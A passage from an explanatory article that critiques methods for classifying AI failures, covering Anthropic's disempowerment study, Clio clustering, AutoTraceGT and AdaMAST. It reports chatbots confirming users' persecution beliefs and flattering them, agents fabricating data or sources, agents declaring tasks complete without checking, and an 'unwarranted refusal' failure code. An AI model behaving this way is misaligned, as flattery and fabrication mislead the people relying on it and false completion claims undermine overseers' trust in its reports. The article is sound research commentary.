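| Reality distortion | 0.076% (1 in 1,300) | 7,200 | 0.048% |
| Value judgment distortion | Between the other two | 7,883 | None found |
| Action distortion | About 1 in 6,000 | 13,172 | 0.018% |

The odds for action distortion come from BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags 'Disempowerment' Risks in Real-World AI Chats*, a news report on the study. Which of the three problems is most common depends on the severity threshold. Reality distortion is the most common among severe cases, but action distortion is well ahead when moderate cases are included.

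About 1 conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. This figure describes users' circumstances, so it includes people in a crisis whom the chatbot helped.

The rates varied greatly by subject. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind, compared with under 1 percent of those about software development. Software made up around 40 percent of the traffic, which partly explains why the overall rates are low. A chatbot that behaved identically to Claude but had fewer programmers among its users could have a higher overall rate.

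Actualized reality distortion amounts to roughly a tenth of the moderate and severe cases, and actualized action distortion to about a fiftieth. This difference doesn't show that users adopt false beliefs more readily than they act on bad advice, because users often say during the conversation that the chatbot has opened their eyes, while someone who regrets sending a message has to return to the same conversation and say so to be counted. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their actualized rates are probably too low. That is plausible, but it assumes few false alarms, and they had refined the prompts for detecting actualized cases on only a handful of real examples.

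In a separate collection of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. This strengthens the case for defining the harm first, because a team that built its taxonomy from users' complaints would have found few of these conversations.

The researchers also applied their ratings to over 500,000 of these user-rated conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025. Disempowerment potential became more common, especially from about June 2025. The same model rated each month's conversations using the same instructions, so a rise in standards, like the one Chen and colleagues found among Chatbot Arena voters, can't explain the trend. It might be explained by a change in who leaves ratings or in what people are willing to tell a chatbot.

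### How well the ratings were checked

To test whether Opus applied the definitions correctly, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Opus chose the same level as the person 74 percent of the time and was within one level 96 percent of the time.

The paper's main text gives only the second figure, agreement within one level, which is a lenient measure on a four-level scale. A rater who answered "mild" every time would be within one level of everything except the severe cases. The best-known findings are about severe cases, where an error of one level changes whether a case counts as severe. Only one person did the rating, so there is no measure of how closely two people would agree.

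The 50 conversations also can't show how many of the severe ratings are false alarms. Opus rated about 1,140 conversations in the main sample as severe reality distortion. If it wrongly gave that rating to just 1 in 150 of the conversations that passed the first filter, nearly two thirds of the 1,140 would be mistakes. Fifty conversations are far too few to detect an error rate that low. People could check by reading a random sample of the conversations marked severe, but the team's privacy rules did not allow anyone to read conversations from the main sample.

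The first filter, by contrast, lowers the rates. On a test set of 5,000 user-rated conversations, Haiku discarded 12 percent of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

### How clustering found patterns

The team based the study's definitions partly on data and partly on reasoning from first principles. Before writing them, they had a language model summarize what user-rated conversations revealed about power and empowerment, and they grouped similar summaries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then asked a researcher about invented examples until it judged that the boundaries between the levels were clear. The definitions came before the December sample, which is a sensible order because the conversations that suggested the categories were not the ones used for the main count.

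After the count, the team returned to induction to find out what was happening inside each category. They used a technique from Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, which describes a system that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. It works in five steps:

1. A language model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done, in at most two sentences and without names.
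2. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the answers into a chosen number of groups, *k*. It sets *k* center points, assigns each answer to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
4. A language model reads 50 answers from each group and 50 similar ones from outside it, then writes a name and a short description.
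5. A language model proposes broader headings and places each group under one of them, repeating this until there are few enough headings to browse.

To protect privacy, Clio discards groups that contain too few conversations or accounts, and a model deletes any group whose description still reveals private information. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

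Clustering can reveal patterns that nobody would notice by reading one conversation at a time. Clio found a large group of requests for search-engine keywords on a single topic, coming from many accounts. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were being used together to produce spam.

In the disempowerment study, Opus described how the chatbot and the user behaved in each moderate or severe conversation, and the team clustered these descriptions. The most common mechanism of reality distortion was agreeing with what the user already believed. In one cluster, the chatbot answered claims of surveillance and persecution with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN." The chatbot also often made precise claims about things nobody could know, but it rarely invented things outright.

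The clusters also revealed a mistake in the ratings that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Among the 539 conversations counted as users treating the chatbot as an authority, the second most common pattern was the reverse, with users making the chatbot call them "Master" or act as their servant. The classifier had apparently detected a hierarchy without distinguishing who was in charge.

### What clustering does to rare behaviors

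Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviors, such as a single case of extreme misuse. Clio's minimum group sizes remove small groups. Even without them, k-means assigns every conversation to a group, so an unusual one usually joins the nearest large group, whose name describes most of its conversations. When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it drops the minimum sizes, but an isolated case can still end up in a group about something else.

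The 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion make up about 1 in 200 of the main sample. If the team had clustered the whole sample by topic, most of these conversations would probably have been scattered among groups about relationships, health or spirituality. Defining the harm first let the team filter for them, which made the patterns within them large enough to see.

### Why a cluster is not yet a category

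The number of named clusters mostly reflects the amount of data, so it is a poor guide to how many kinds of behavior exist, and the clusters are not a ready-made failure taxonomy. The team found 562 clusters of vulnerability in 31,222 conversations and 8 clusters of authority projection in 539, an average of 56 and 67 conversations per cluster. The averages for the other five scales are between 54 and 64. The gap between 562 and 8 is therefore weak evidence that people are vulnerable in many more ways than they defer to chatbots.

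Clio normally groups conversations with k-means, and Tamkin and colleagues set the number of clusters, *k*, according to the size of the dataset. They keep the exact values secret because people could use them to work out how much coordinated abuse would go unnoticed. They also found that conversations form a continuum without clear gaps, so k-means imposes boundaries that aren't in the data.

The names can also depend on which 50 answers are randomly sampled. For the broader headings, Clio's prompt slightly favors names that clearly describe harmful behavior. This makes sense for a team looking for abuse, but it means the headings are not neutral descriptions.

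A more basic difficulty is that k-means groups texts by similarity, and similar texts can describe different failures. In the office example from the first section, clustering by task would probably group the false booking of a meeting room with the unrequested cancellation, because both involve meetings. It would separate the false booking from the false claim that everyone had received a report, although they are the same failure. Sharma and colleagues reduced this problem by asking for descriptions of behavior, but whoever writes the question still decides which similarities count.

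Clio's best-known accuracy figure doesn't resolve these doubts. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the known topics with 94 percent accuracy, but the researchers had given it the 20 correct top-level categories to sort its groups into. When Clio created its own categories, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics in one that also covered troubleshooting technology.

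A cluster becomes a category when someone writes a definition for it, with rules for unclear cases, and other people can apply that definition to conversations outside the cluster. The disempowerment study skips this step when it estimates how common each mechanism is. Opus labeled the cluster descriptions, not the conversations, and each label counted for every conversation in the cluster. If a description mentions flattery, all of the cluster's 50 or so conversations count as flattery, including any without it. The team also noticed that some descriptions did not match the conversations very well.

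### What a fixed concept leaves out

Sharma and colleagues published their prompts so that others could apply the same definitions to other chatbots. The rates would be comparable if other teams also used the same model as the rater and compared conversations on similar subjects. An outside paper, *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), compared a course on using AI with the study's categories and concluded that the course paid too little attention to people's emotional relationships with AI. The paper warns that this comparison invites after-the-fact rationalization because its author made it after reading the study.

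Published definitions and examples also make it easier to disagree with the paper's labels. In one example, a parent asks whether to give in to a three-year-old who is having a tantrum because the television is off. Two replies advise keeping it off, but the paper labels one of them as supporting disempowerment. The main difference is that the other reply tells the parent "you know your kid and your situation best." A reader could reasonably object that a tired parent who asks a direct question loses no power by getting a direct answer.

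Because the study defines the harm first, it leaves out harms that don't fit the definition. It counts lost skills only if people need them to understand the world or to act on their values. It excludes users who harm others with the chatbot's help, because the first filter removes people with malicious aims. It also misses harm that builds up over many conversations, because it rates each one separately. Only a mistake by the classifier revealed the users who made the chatbot call them "Master". Sharma and colleagues suggest that such conversations might inflate people's sense of their own authority, but none of their scales measures that.

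Haiku filtered out about 93 percent of the conversations before the detailed rating. A team with permission to read some of these could open-code a random sample, without starting from the disempowerment categories. Any harm they found would be one that the concept doesn't cover or that the filter missed, and the definitions would help them tell which.

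## Automating grounded theory: AutoTraceGT

Open coding by hand is slow, and even the MAST experts must have skimmed many of their traces. Lu and colleagues built AutoTraceGT, a program in which language models do all the work, from the first codes to the final theory. Producing one codebook with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini cost between $0.74 and $1.91. They estimate that human coding costs $3.33 per trace, assuming eight minutes per trace at $25 an hour. At these prices, a team could afford a new codebook for every agent it builds, if the categories are good enough to use.

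### The procedure

AutoTraceGT gives language models four roles, each with its own prompt, and works in rounds.

1. The program draws a random batch of 30 traces that it hasn't used before.
2. The open coder reads each trace in chunks of 50 messages and carries a short memo from one chunk to the next. For each episode, it records a code of two to five words, the step numbers and a word-for-word quote as evidence.
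3. The axial coder groups the batch's codes into categories, defines each one and lists the codes that belong to it. It also describes how the categories are related, notes whether each appears in failed traces, successful ones or both, and sets aside codes that don't fit anywhere.
4. The manager compares the new categories with the codebook so far. It can add a category, merge it into an existing one, split one or flag a problem, and it logs the reason each time. Its instructions favor merging.
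5. If additions made up less than 20 percent of the manager's actions in two consecutive rounds, the program stops. Otherwise it returns to step 1.
6. The theoretical coder reads the finished codebook and the log, chooses a core category and writes an account of why traces succeed or fail.

The open coder's prompt instructs the model to name the kind of behavior rather than describe the action. If a system requests the same directory three times, the code should be "re-examines same ground without advancing" rather than "requests directory listing repeatedly." The prompt also bans technical words such as "hallucination" and instructs the model to rewrite any code it could have written before reading the trace. That last instruction is sensible, but a model can't reliably tell which of its ideas came from the trace and which came from its training.

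Suppose an agent has to fix a function that returns the wrong date. This trace and its second code are invented, but the categories come from AutoTraceGT's analysis of SWE-agent, a system that repairs software. The agent lists the same folder three times, and the open coder labels this "re-examines same ground without advancing." The agent then inserts a badly indented fix into the wrong file, and the program stops running. The open coder labels this "damages working code" and quotes the error message.

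The axial coder groups the second code with similar codes from the batch in a category called "syntax-breaking edits." The manager merges this category into "edit application errors," which is already in the codebook. In the actual analysis, "edit application errors" began with 9 supporting members, absorbed 10 proposed categories, and had 84 members by the tenth version of the codebook.

Finally, the theoretical coder relates the categories to each other. In its account of SWE-agent, successful runs tend to reproduce the bug before changing any code. Failed runs rely on broad rewrites, unchecked assumptions or tests that don't reproduce the problem. The invented trace fits this account because the agent never checked what date the function returned.

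The merged category is broad, covering bad indentation, edits to the wrong file and duplicated code. A syntax checker would catch bad indentation but not a well-formed edit to the wrong file. A manager that tends to merge proposals can therefore produce catch-all labels like "inefficient plan," which Lu and colleagues criticized in the human taxonomy. However, AutoTraceGT keeps the quote and step numbers for every code, so a person can go back to the category's 84 members and divide them. The log also records which proposals the manager merged and why, information that few human-made taxonomies include.

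### When the program stops

Lu and colleagues chose the 20 percent threshold because it was the smallest value that let the program finish within a reasonable computing budget on every dataset, so their definition of "enough data" depended partly on that budget. Most runs ended below the threshold. In 12 runs on SWE-agent, the median share of additions at the end was 5.6 percent and the highest was 16.7 percent. Lowering the threshold to 10 percent made GPT-4.1-mini process seven more batches on average, or about 210 more traces.

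The codebook starts empty, so nearly all the manager's actions in the first round must be additions, and the program can't normally stop before the third round. On Tau-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the GPT-5-mini run in the paper's cost table stopped at this minimum of three batches. Two of the datasets used for comparison with human taxonomies contain only 50 traces each. That is less than two full batches at the stated size, so the program would have run out of traces before it could meet its stopping rule. Lu and colleagues may have used smaller batches, but they don't report doing so.

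They tested whether the preference for merging made the additions stop. With a prompt that treated adding and merging equally, the average share of additions on SWE-agent barely changed, from 12.5 to 12.9 percent, but the codebook grew from 20 categories to 26. So the rule still stops the program under a different prompt, but the number of categories depends considerably on the prompt's wording.

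Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their stopping rule isn't the same as saturation in grounded theory. AutoTraceGT counts only new categories, not new properties of existing ones. The manager extended the definition of "edit application errors" twice after the first round, and neither change counted against stopping.

The program also draws traces at random in its main experiments instead of using theoretical sampling. Lu and colleagues tried choosing traces according to the current codebook, which is closer to what Glaser and Strauss intended. This left fewer rarely used categories and gave the list an estimated completeness of about 0.99, but it took longer to reach the stopping point, so they kept random sampling.

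The program stops early, so it builds each codebook from far fewer traces than the study's reported total. Lu and colleagues describe tests on more than 7,500 traces, although the datasets in their table add up to 6,180. The three GPT-5-mini codebooks whose costs they report took three, four and six batches, or roughly 90 to 180 traces each.

### Would another run produce the same codebook?

To test stability, Lu and colleagues used Tau-Bench, SWE-agent and Go-Browse, a collection of web-browsing runs. For each dataset, they ran AutoTraceGT three times with each of four models, on separate sets of traces. They used an embedding model to measure how similar the codebooks were. Codebooks from the same dataset and model had an average similarity of 0.923, where 1 is the maximum. Codebooks that differed in dataset, model or both had a median similarity of 0.791.

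The gap between 0.923 and 0.791 is good evidence that the program finds something specific to each dataset and model. But a score of 0.923 doesn't mean that two codebooks share 92 percent of their categories. Codebooks about different subjects already score close to 0.8, and the codebooks with 20 and 26 categories from the merging test scored 0.957. Because six extra categories barely lower the score, a high score can't show that two runs divide the failures in the same way. For a taxonomy, consistent divisions matter more than a general similarity of subject, because the divisions determine the counts.

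Codebooks from different models also covered one another better than codebooks from different datasets did. All four models came from OpenAI and might behave similarly, so Lu and colleagues also ran Google's Gemini 3 Flash on SWE-agent. It reached the stopping point after a median of four batches, with a median of 11 categories. This shows that the stopping rule works with another company's model. They don't report how far its categories overlap with those from OpenAI's models, so it's unclear whether it finds the same failures.

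### Comparison with a human taxonomy

The human taxonomy comes from *AgentDebug*, a project that classifies errors by the part of the agent at fault: memory, reflection, planning, action or the surrounding system. It covers the benchmarks ALFWorld (simulated household tasks), GAIA (questions that require research) and WebShop (online shopping). GPT-5-mini built a codebook from the same traces, and GPT-5 judged which categories in the codebook described the same failure as a category in the human taxonomy.

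| | ALFWorld | GAIA | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human categories | 15 | 11 | 10 |
| AutoTraceGT categories | 20 | 17 | 13 |
| Recall | 75.0% | 73.7% | 90.9% |
| Precision | 60.0% | 63.2% | 88.9% |
| Explanations matched | 82.4% | 58.0% | 87.9% |

Recall should be the share of human categories that the codebook covers, and precision should be the share of the codebook's categories that match a human category. The last row shows the share of traces in which some AutoTraceGT category covers the explanation that a human expert wrote.

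The reported percentages don't follow from the category counts. Three quarters of 15 categories would be 11.25, and GAIA's two figures look like 14 and 12 out of 19, although neither list has 19 entries. Elsewhere, Lu and colleagues report 7, 8 and 2 unmatched categories for the three benchmarks, which would give precisions of 65, 53 and 85 percent. Neither the main text nor the appendix gives a formula. Readers can reasonably conclude that AutoTraceGT recovers most of the human categories, but they can't rely on the exact figures.

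The size of the human study is also unclear. Lu and colleagues write that experts coded about 500 traces per benchmark, but the project's public repository, ulab-uiuc's *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures*, lists only 200 annotated traces, 100 from ALFWorld and 50 from each of the other two benchmarks. The experts may have read more traces than they published, but AutoTraceGT had only those 200.

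The last row is more useful to an engineer than recall because it accounts for how often each failure occurs. On GAIA, 42 percent of the experts' explanations matched no category, even though the codebook recovered most of the human-identified failure modes. Some of those explanations may be too specific to match any category, but this is still a lot of failures to leave out.

Working in rounds seems to help. When GPT-5-mini wrote a codebook in a single pass, from as many traces as would fit in one prompt, recall was lower on every benchmark, at 60.0, 54.5 and 63.6 percent. The single-pass codebooks were also shorter, with 10 to 12 categories, so they had fewer chances to match a human category. On ALFWorld, the single pass had higher precision, at 70 percent compared with 60 percent for working in rounds.

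### Did the human experts miss these categories?

Lu and colleagues argue that the 17 unmatched categories show systematic gaps in the human taxonomy. They give one example for each benchmark:

- In ALFWorld, "noncompliant inaction" means that the agent takes no permitted action when it has to take one. The human labels "invalid action" and "impossible action" both assume that it attempted something.
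- In GAIA, "signaled-but-unrealized shifts" is the unfulfilled change of plan mentioned in the first section.
- In WebShop, "mode oscillation without synthesis" is the switching between turning pages and starting over, also mentioned there.

A category can also be unmatched because it splits a human one, because the program made it up, or because the judge overlooked a match. The WebShop example is a split, since Lu and colleagues say that the human label "inefficient plan" includes it. Under its instructions, the judge must reject a match between a broad label and one of the many things that label covers, so splits like this count as unmatched. The split may well be useful, but the experts had not missed the behavior. The human taxonomy might cover the GAIA example too. The repository lists "misalignment" as a type of action error, and if this means an action that departs from the agent's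 plan, it would cover an announced change that never happens.

Invented categories seem rare. Two graduate students reviewed all 17 categories, along with excerpts from the traces, and judged that each described a real behavior. They agreed that 14 were related to failure and one was neutral, and they disagreed about the other two. They also saw the program's memos, which may have made its reading more persuasive. Nobody asked them whether the human taxonomy already covered each category.

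Errors by the judge, GPT-5, are a bigger problem. In a separate check, the same students compared 100 pairs of human and AutoTraceGT categories, half of which GPT-5 had called non-matches. Both students considered 7 of those 50 to be matches, so by their standard GPT-5 was wrong about at least 14 percent of them. A category counts as unmatched only if GPT-5 rejects every human category for its benchmark as a match, which takes 10 to 15 comparisons. If each rejection had a 14 percent chance of being wrong, about 80 to 90 percent of the unmatched categories would have a human counterpart.

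That estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that the 50 pairs were a random sample and that the errors were spread evenly. The same errors would mean that AutoTraceGT's true recall is higher than reported. But the calculation shows that the check doesn't support the claim of 17 new categories. The two students could settle this by comparing each of the 17 with the complete human list.

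Lu and colleagues also compared AutoTraceGT's theories with the experts' explanation of failure, which was that early errors spread by distorting later planning. In AutoTraceGT's theories, the agent stops responding to feedback and repeats its original mistake. The two accounts are compatible but not quite the same, because an agent can respond well to feedback and still build on an early mistake that the feedback doesn't reveal.

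### Using the codebook to predict failure

If the categories capture what goes wrong, they should help predict which runs will fail. Lu and colleagues built codebooks from one set of traces and tested them on another. A language model read the first half of each test trace and marked which categories were present, and a conventional classifier then predicted the run's outcome from those marks.

The most informative comparison is with a simpler codebook that a model wrote after seeing a few example traces in its prompt. The table shows the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for predictions no better than chance and 1 for perfect ones. AutoTraceGT's score comes first in each pair.

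| Model | Tau-Bench | Go-Browse | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.153 / **0.245** | 0.282 / **0.325** | **0.314** / 0.274 |
| GPT-5 | 0.120 / **0.202** | **0.498** / 0.343 | **0.326** / 0.320 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.151 / **0.257** | **0.374** / 0.370 | **0.350** / 0.272 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.190 / **0.211** | **0.383** / 0.244 | **0.278** / 0.126 |

AutoTraceGT did better than the simpler codebook with every model on SWE-agent and with three of the four on Go-Browse, though two of those wins were tiny. On Tau-Bench, the simpler codebook did better with all four models. Sorting the Tau-Bench traces into ten clusters of similar text, without a codebook, also gave better predictions (0.268) than AutoTraceGT with GPT-5-mini.

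One possible reason is that the Tau-Bench theory concerns events late in a run. According to the theory, successful agents sort out the customer's identity, records and payment before acting, while failing agents discover a payment problem after committing to a course of action. A classifier given only the first half of a run would often miss that discovery.

According to the abstract, AutoTraceGT's codebook outperforms language models that predict failure directly. This holds in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, but the direct predictions on Tau-Bench were barely better than chance. Combining AutoTraceGT's codebook with the simpler one gave the best results overall, beating both the simpler codebook alone and direct prediction in 10 of the 12 combinations. An engineer who only wants early warnings could start with the simpler codebook and add AutoTraceGT's categories if they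 improve the predictions.

The categories also helped refine an explanation. On Go-Browse, clicking a visible button was associated with success, but clicking one and declaring the task complete without checking was associated with failure. These associations don't independently test the theory, because the axial coder had information about which traces had failed when it formed the categories.

### Language models as inductive coders

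In studies of interviews and surveys, language models have had mixed success at forming categories. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) reviews earlier research and finds that models are more reliable at applying a codebook than at making one. In one study it cites, 31 percent of the codes GPT-4 created from medical-education transcripts matched human codes, and reviewers considered another 42 percent unreasonable.

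Newer models do better. *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (2026) measured how similarly GPT-5 and people grouped the same material. On a scale where 1 is identical and 0 is chance, the score was 0.61 for codes and 0.54 for broader themes, compared with 0.68 for the human coders' own consistency. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), evaluators who didn't know the source preferred a model's codes to those of experienced researchers 61 percent of the time, but also found the model's codes fragmented and repetitive. Evaluators in *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (2025) tended to rate models higher on easy sentences and people higher on complex ones. If these results carry over to agent traces, which are a different kind of material, a person's time is better spent on AutoTraceGT's groupings and the hardest trace passages than on its routine codes.

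Researchers who took part in *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* (2025) warned that people who skip open coding don't become familiar with their data. Even when the automated codes are good, a team that has never read its agent's traces will find it hard to notice what a codebook leaves out. The blog post *Exploring Agent-Assisted Qualitative Analysis* adds that the right analysis depends on facts outside the data, such as what the researcher wants to find out and who will use the answer. AutoTraceGT's prompts request behavioral patterns in general, without specifying whether the reader is an engineer who wants to repair the agent or a company deciding whether to buy it.

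Models may also share blind spots. If every leading model classifies some behavior as normal, repeating the analysis with a different model won't reveal it. Lu and colleagues recognize this risk and recommend treating the categories as hypotheses for people to review.

The OPPO AI Agent Team kept people more involved when building the taxonomy in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), which covers 14 failure modes of agents that search the web and write long reports. Five models from different companies did the open coding. On one set of material, each produced between 17 and 197 codes, so the choice of model greatly affects how finely the first codes divide the data. The team merged similar codes and dropped rare ones, which left 51 concepts. Human experts then helped reduce these to 14 categories over three rounds of coding and discussion.

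Unlike AutoTraceGT, this procedure started with three example categories in the prompt, partly based on MAST. One of them, "failure to understand requirements," reappears in the final taxonomy with one word of its definition changed and accounts for 10.55 percent of the failures. The category may be sound, but because the prompt supplied it, its presence in the taxonomy isn't evidence that it emerged from the reports.

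The most common failure, at 18.95 percent, is "strategic content fabrication," in which an agent invents data or sources that look scholarly. Like "deceiving the user" in the first section, the name implies an intent that a finished report can't show.

The OPPO team declared saturation after it coded 36 more records from two agents it had not used to build the taxonomy and found no new category. Using different agents made this a better test than AutoTraceGT's stopping rule, which relies only on more traces from the same dataset. But 36 records are too few to rule out uncommon failures. A failure that occurs in 1 record in 50 would be missing from a random sample of that size almost half the time.

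## A separate taxonomy for each system: AdaMAST

AutoTraceGT makes it easy to build a new codebook for every agent. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, July 2026), from the team that developed MAST, argues that doing so is also necessary. It presents AdaMAST, a program that reads one system's traces and writes a failure taxonomy for that system alone.

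The AdaMAST paper argues that a general list can't name failures that depend on a system's roles or its subject. For example, some systems have a "refiner," an agent that revises answers after criticism, and its revisions may not improve anything. Nobody could have listed this failure before someone built a system with a refiner. In a programming contest, an agent may take the best-looking option at each step when the problem requires dynamic programming, and a science agent may produce a derivation that is numerically consistent but violates a physical law. MAST has no mode for either mistake and could at best record that no agent caught it.

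### How AdaMAST builds a taxonomy

The team set only three broad groups in advance, which it calls axes, and let the program determine the codes. The axes sort failures by where an engineer would fix them. The examples come from a system that solves competition problems from the OlympiadBench benchmark.

| Axis | What to repair | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System | The software around the agents | The final answer breaks the required format |
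| Role | One agent's job | The refiner fails to improve an answer after criticism |
| Domain | Knowledge of the task | The solver lists edge cases but doesn't check them |

A system without distinct roles gets no role codes. For example, the taxonomy for a simple solver and verifier working on university-level math has 4 system codes and 9 domain codes. In the taxonomy for a multi-agent programming system, 13 of the 25 codes concern roles. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, AdaMAST used the phases of planning, editing and verifying in place of roles.

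The program works in four phases:

1. **Analysis.** A language model reads a sample of traces and describes the subject, the agents' roles and the typical errors. A script without a language model looks for patterns such as loops, refusals and tool errors.
2. **Curation.** The model proposes codes for each axis, with definitions and evidence.
3. **Consolidation.** The model removes duplicates and unsupported codes, corrects names and looks for gaps.
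4. **Agreement.** Four language models label traces that the program has held out, to test whether they can apply the codes consistently.

Some of the ideas for codes come from the model, although Cemri and colleagues write that every code comes from the traces. During the analysis phase, the model suggests likely system and domain failures before it searches individual traces for support. The program keeps a suggestion only if it finds evidence. This test is weaker than it sounds because a long trace will usually contain something that resembles a common failure. AutoTraceGT's prompt, by contrast, discourages such codes.

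Three of the four system codes in the Claude Code taxonomy cover format errors, looping and unwarranted refusal, which a model could easily suggest without reading any traces. When a model later judged 150 sessions, it found none of these three failures and only 16 of the taxonomy's 32 codes. The other 16 may describe rare failures, or they may reflect the expectations of the model that proposed them more than the agent's behavior. In the SWE-agent taxonomy, by contrast, all 30 codes appeared at least once in 223 traces. An audit of 203 taxonomies found that the median list shrank from 24 codes to 20 between the first draft and the final version, but it doesn't show how many codes were dropped for lack of evidence.

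### Consistent codes and correct codes

In each round of the agreement phase, four models label the same five traces. They look for errors separately and keep those that at least two models found. They then sort each error by axis, assign codes and discuss their disagreements. The program accepts the taxonomy if the average kappa between pairs of models is at least 0.75 and coverage is at least 0.70. After a failed round, it merges, adds or relabels codes and tries again, for up to five rounds.

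Cemri and colleagues note that passing this test shows the models can apply the codes consistently, but "it does not certify that its codes are correct." For example, all four models might blame a refiner for a bad answer even though the refiner had corrected it and another agent had discarded the correction.

Consistency also depends on which model does the labeling. *Who Writes the Codebook?* (Tamme, Hantel and Schepers, 2026) had eight models code 13,166 interview passages. On a scale similar to kappa, repeated runs of the same model agreed at 0.78 to 0.91 on a shared codebook, while different models agreed at only about 0.69.

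The test is lenient even as a measure of consistency. The kappa is calculated only on the broad area of each failure, so two models can choose different codes within the same area and still count as agreeing. A poor taxonomy also gets five chances to pass by luck. If it had a 30 percent chance of passing each round, and the edits made no difference, it would have an 83 percent chance of passing at least once.

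To test whether the codes were correct, the team compared them with human judgments. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) provides a general taxonomy of agent errors, based largely on earlier research, and 148 traces that four software engineering experts labeled with it. Reviewers later checked 63 of the traces and changed the labels on about 5 percent of the steps. AdaMAST generated 29 codes for the 117 traces from GAIA, without using the experts' labels. A panel of four models then labeled those traces twice, once with AdaMAST's codes and once with TRAIL's 20 categories. The panel's agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, was 0.682 with AdaMAST's codes and 0.516 with TRAIL's categories, even though the experts had used TRAIL's.

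That result is impressive, but it covers only three broad areas: reasoning, planning and system execution. For TRAIL's individual categories, kappa was about 0.34. The 0.682 also depends on counting an area as present if any one of the four models marked it. Requiring two models lowers it to 0.500, and requiring three lowers it to 0.307. The models therefore seem to mark too few failures individually, so anything that makes them mark more could raise the score. A list of 29 codes might do this simply because it gives them more to look for than a list of 20. Scores for TRAIL's categories at the stricter settings would help settle this, but the paper doesn't give them. Agreement with the experts also depends on the prompt. With a two-model threshold, a version that required evidence and let the models discuss their labels reached 0.725.

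The same experiment weakens the case against general lists. A model found a counterpart in TRAIL for 28 of AdaMAST's 29 codes, so the general taxonomy could cover nearly all of these failures. But it couldn't distinguish some of them. Six of the codes, including one for confusing two entities and one for using the wrong date, correspond to TRAIL's "incorrect problem identification." The distinctions may still be valuable, since an engineer would fix a wrong date and a confused identity differently. GAIA's questions are also fairly general, and a general list might do worse on a specialized subject.

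### How much do the taxonomies differ?

Cemri and colleagues' main evidence that systems need their own taxonomies is that the lists for six domains have little in common. They measured this with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of codes that two lists share by the number of different codes in the two lists together:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two lists of 16 codes share 4, they contain 28 different codes in total, and the index is 4/28, or about 0.14. This is also the average that Cemri and colleagues found across the six domains. They describe it as the domains sharing 14 percent of their codes, but in the example each list shares a quarter of its codes with the other. The domains' lists also differ in length, which limits how high the index can be. The list for Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, has 44 codes, and the list for TheoremQA, the university-level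 math questions, has 13. Even if all 13 were on the longer list, the index would be about 0.30.

When the team grouped the codes into common families such as looping and format errors, the average overlap rose to 0.50. The team interprets this as agreement on broad kinds of failure and disagreement on specifics. That seems plausible, but the model might also name or divide the same failures differently each time it runs. Building several taxonomies for one domain and measuring their overlap would test this. If they overlapped by 0.70, the 0.14 overlap between domains would be strong evidence that the domains differ, but if they overlapped by only 0.20, most of the apparent difference would be random variation. The paper reports no such comparison, although the team built several taxonomies for TheoremQA, with between 13 and 21 codes. Lu and colleagues included repeated runs when they tested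 AutoTraceGT.

Studies of related tasks suggest that the baseline could be low or high. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi, 2026) repeatedly asked models for the main themes in the same customer feedback. With Claude Opus 4.8 and 1,000 records, the overlap between runs was equivalent to a Jaccard index of roughly 0.13, almost the same as AdaMAST's figure for different domains. However, the study asked for short lists of top themes, which vary more easily than a full taxonomy, and the result depended heavily on how similar two names had to be to count as a match. In *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025), by contrast, five taxonomies of how models reason covered nearly the same themes when compared by meaning. Most groups of similar features included features from at least four runs, and only one group came from a single run. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies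 in the SE Domain?* (2026) also includes five repeated runs, so the check is practical.

### Is there a true taxonomy to recover?

Random variation would be less of a problem if several different taxonomies could be equally good. Cemri and colleagues say they avoid the word "infer" because it would suggest that there is a hidden true taxonomy to recover, "when there is none." Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, similarly argues that the right statistical clustering depends on its purpose, so researchers should state what they want from it. But Hennig also thinks that reality outside the observer's control seems to make some distinctions inevitable.

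In the interview study by Tamme and colleagues, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-4.1 created different codes about workload from the same interviews. Claude Opus 4.8 created five, with separate codes for working hours and for protected time and recovery, while GPT-4.1 created three, including one for fragmented work. Neither division is false, but researchers can answer different questions with each. Someone using GPT-4.1's codes couldn't directly count how often people mentioned recovery.

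This freedom applies to how a taxonomy divides failures, but not to what happened in a trace. In the office example from the first section, the researcher could choose how to classify the skipped check, but not whether the agent opened the newsletter's links. A code that names a cause can also be wrong, since fixing that cause may make no difference.

### Usefulness as a test

If there is no true list to compare a taxonomy with, researchers can still test whether using it helps. In AdaMAST's most direct test, coding agents used a list of failures to watch for. At set points, such as before submitting a solution, they checked their recent steps against the list and repaired any failures they found. The test used 50 software-repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified Mini and compared AdaMAST with MAST, free-text reflection and no added feedback.

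| Feedback | SWE-agent, one run | Claude Code, three runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 of 50 (50%) | 96 of 150 (64.0%) |
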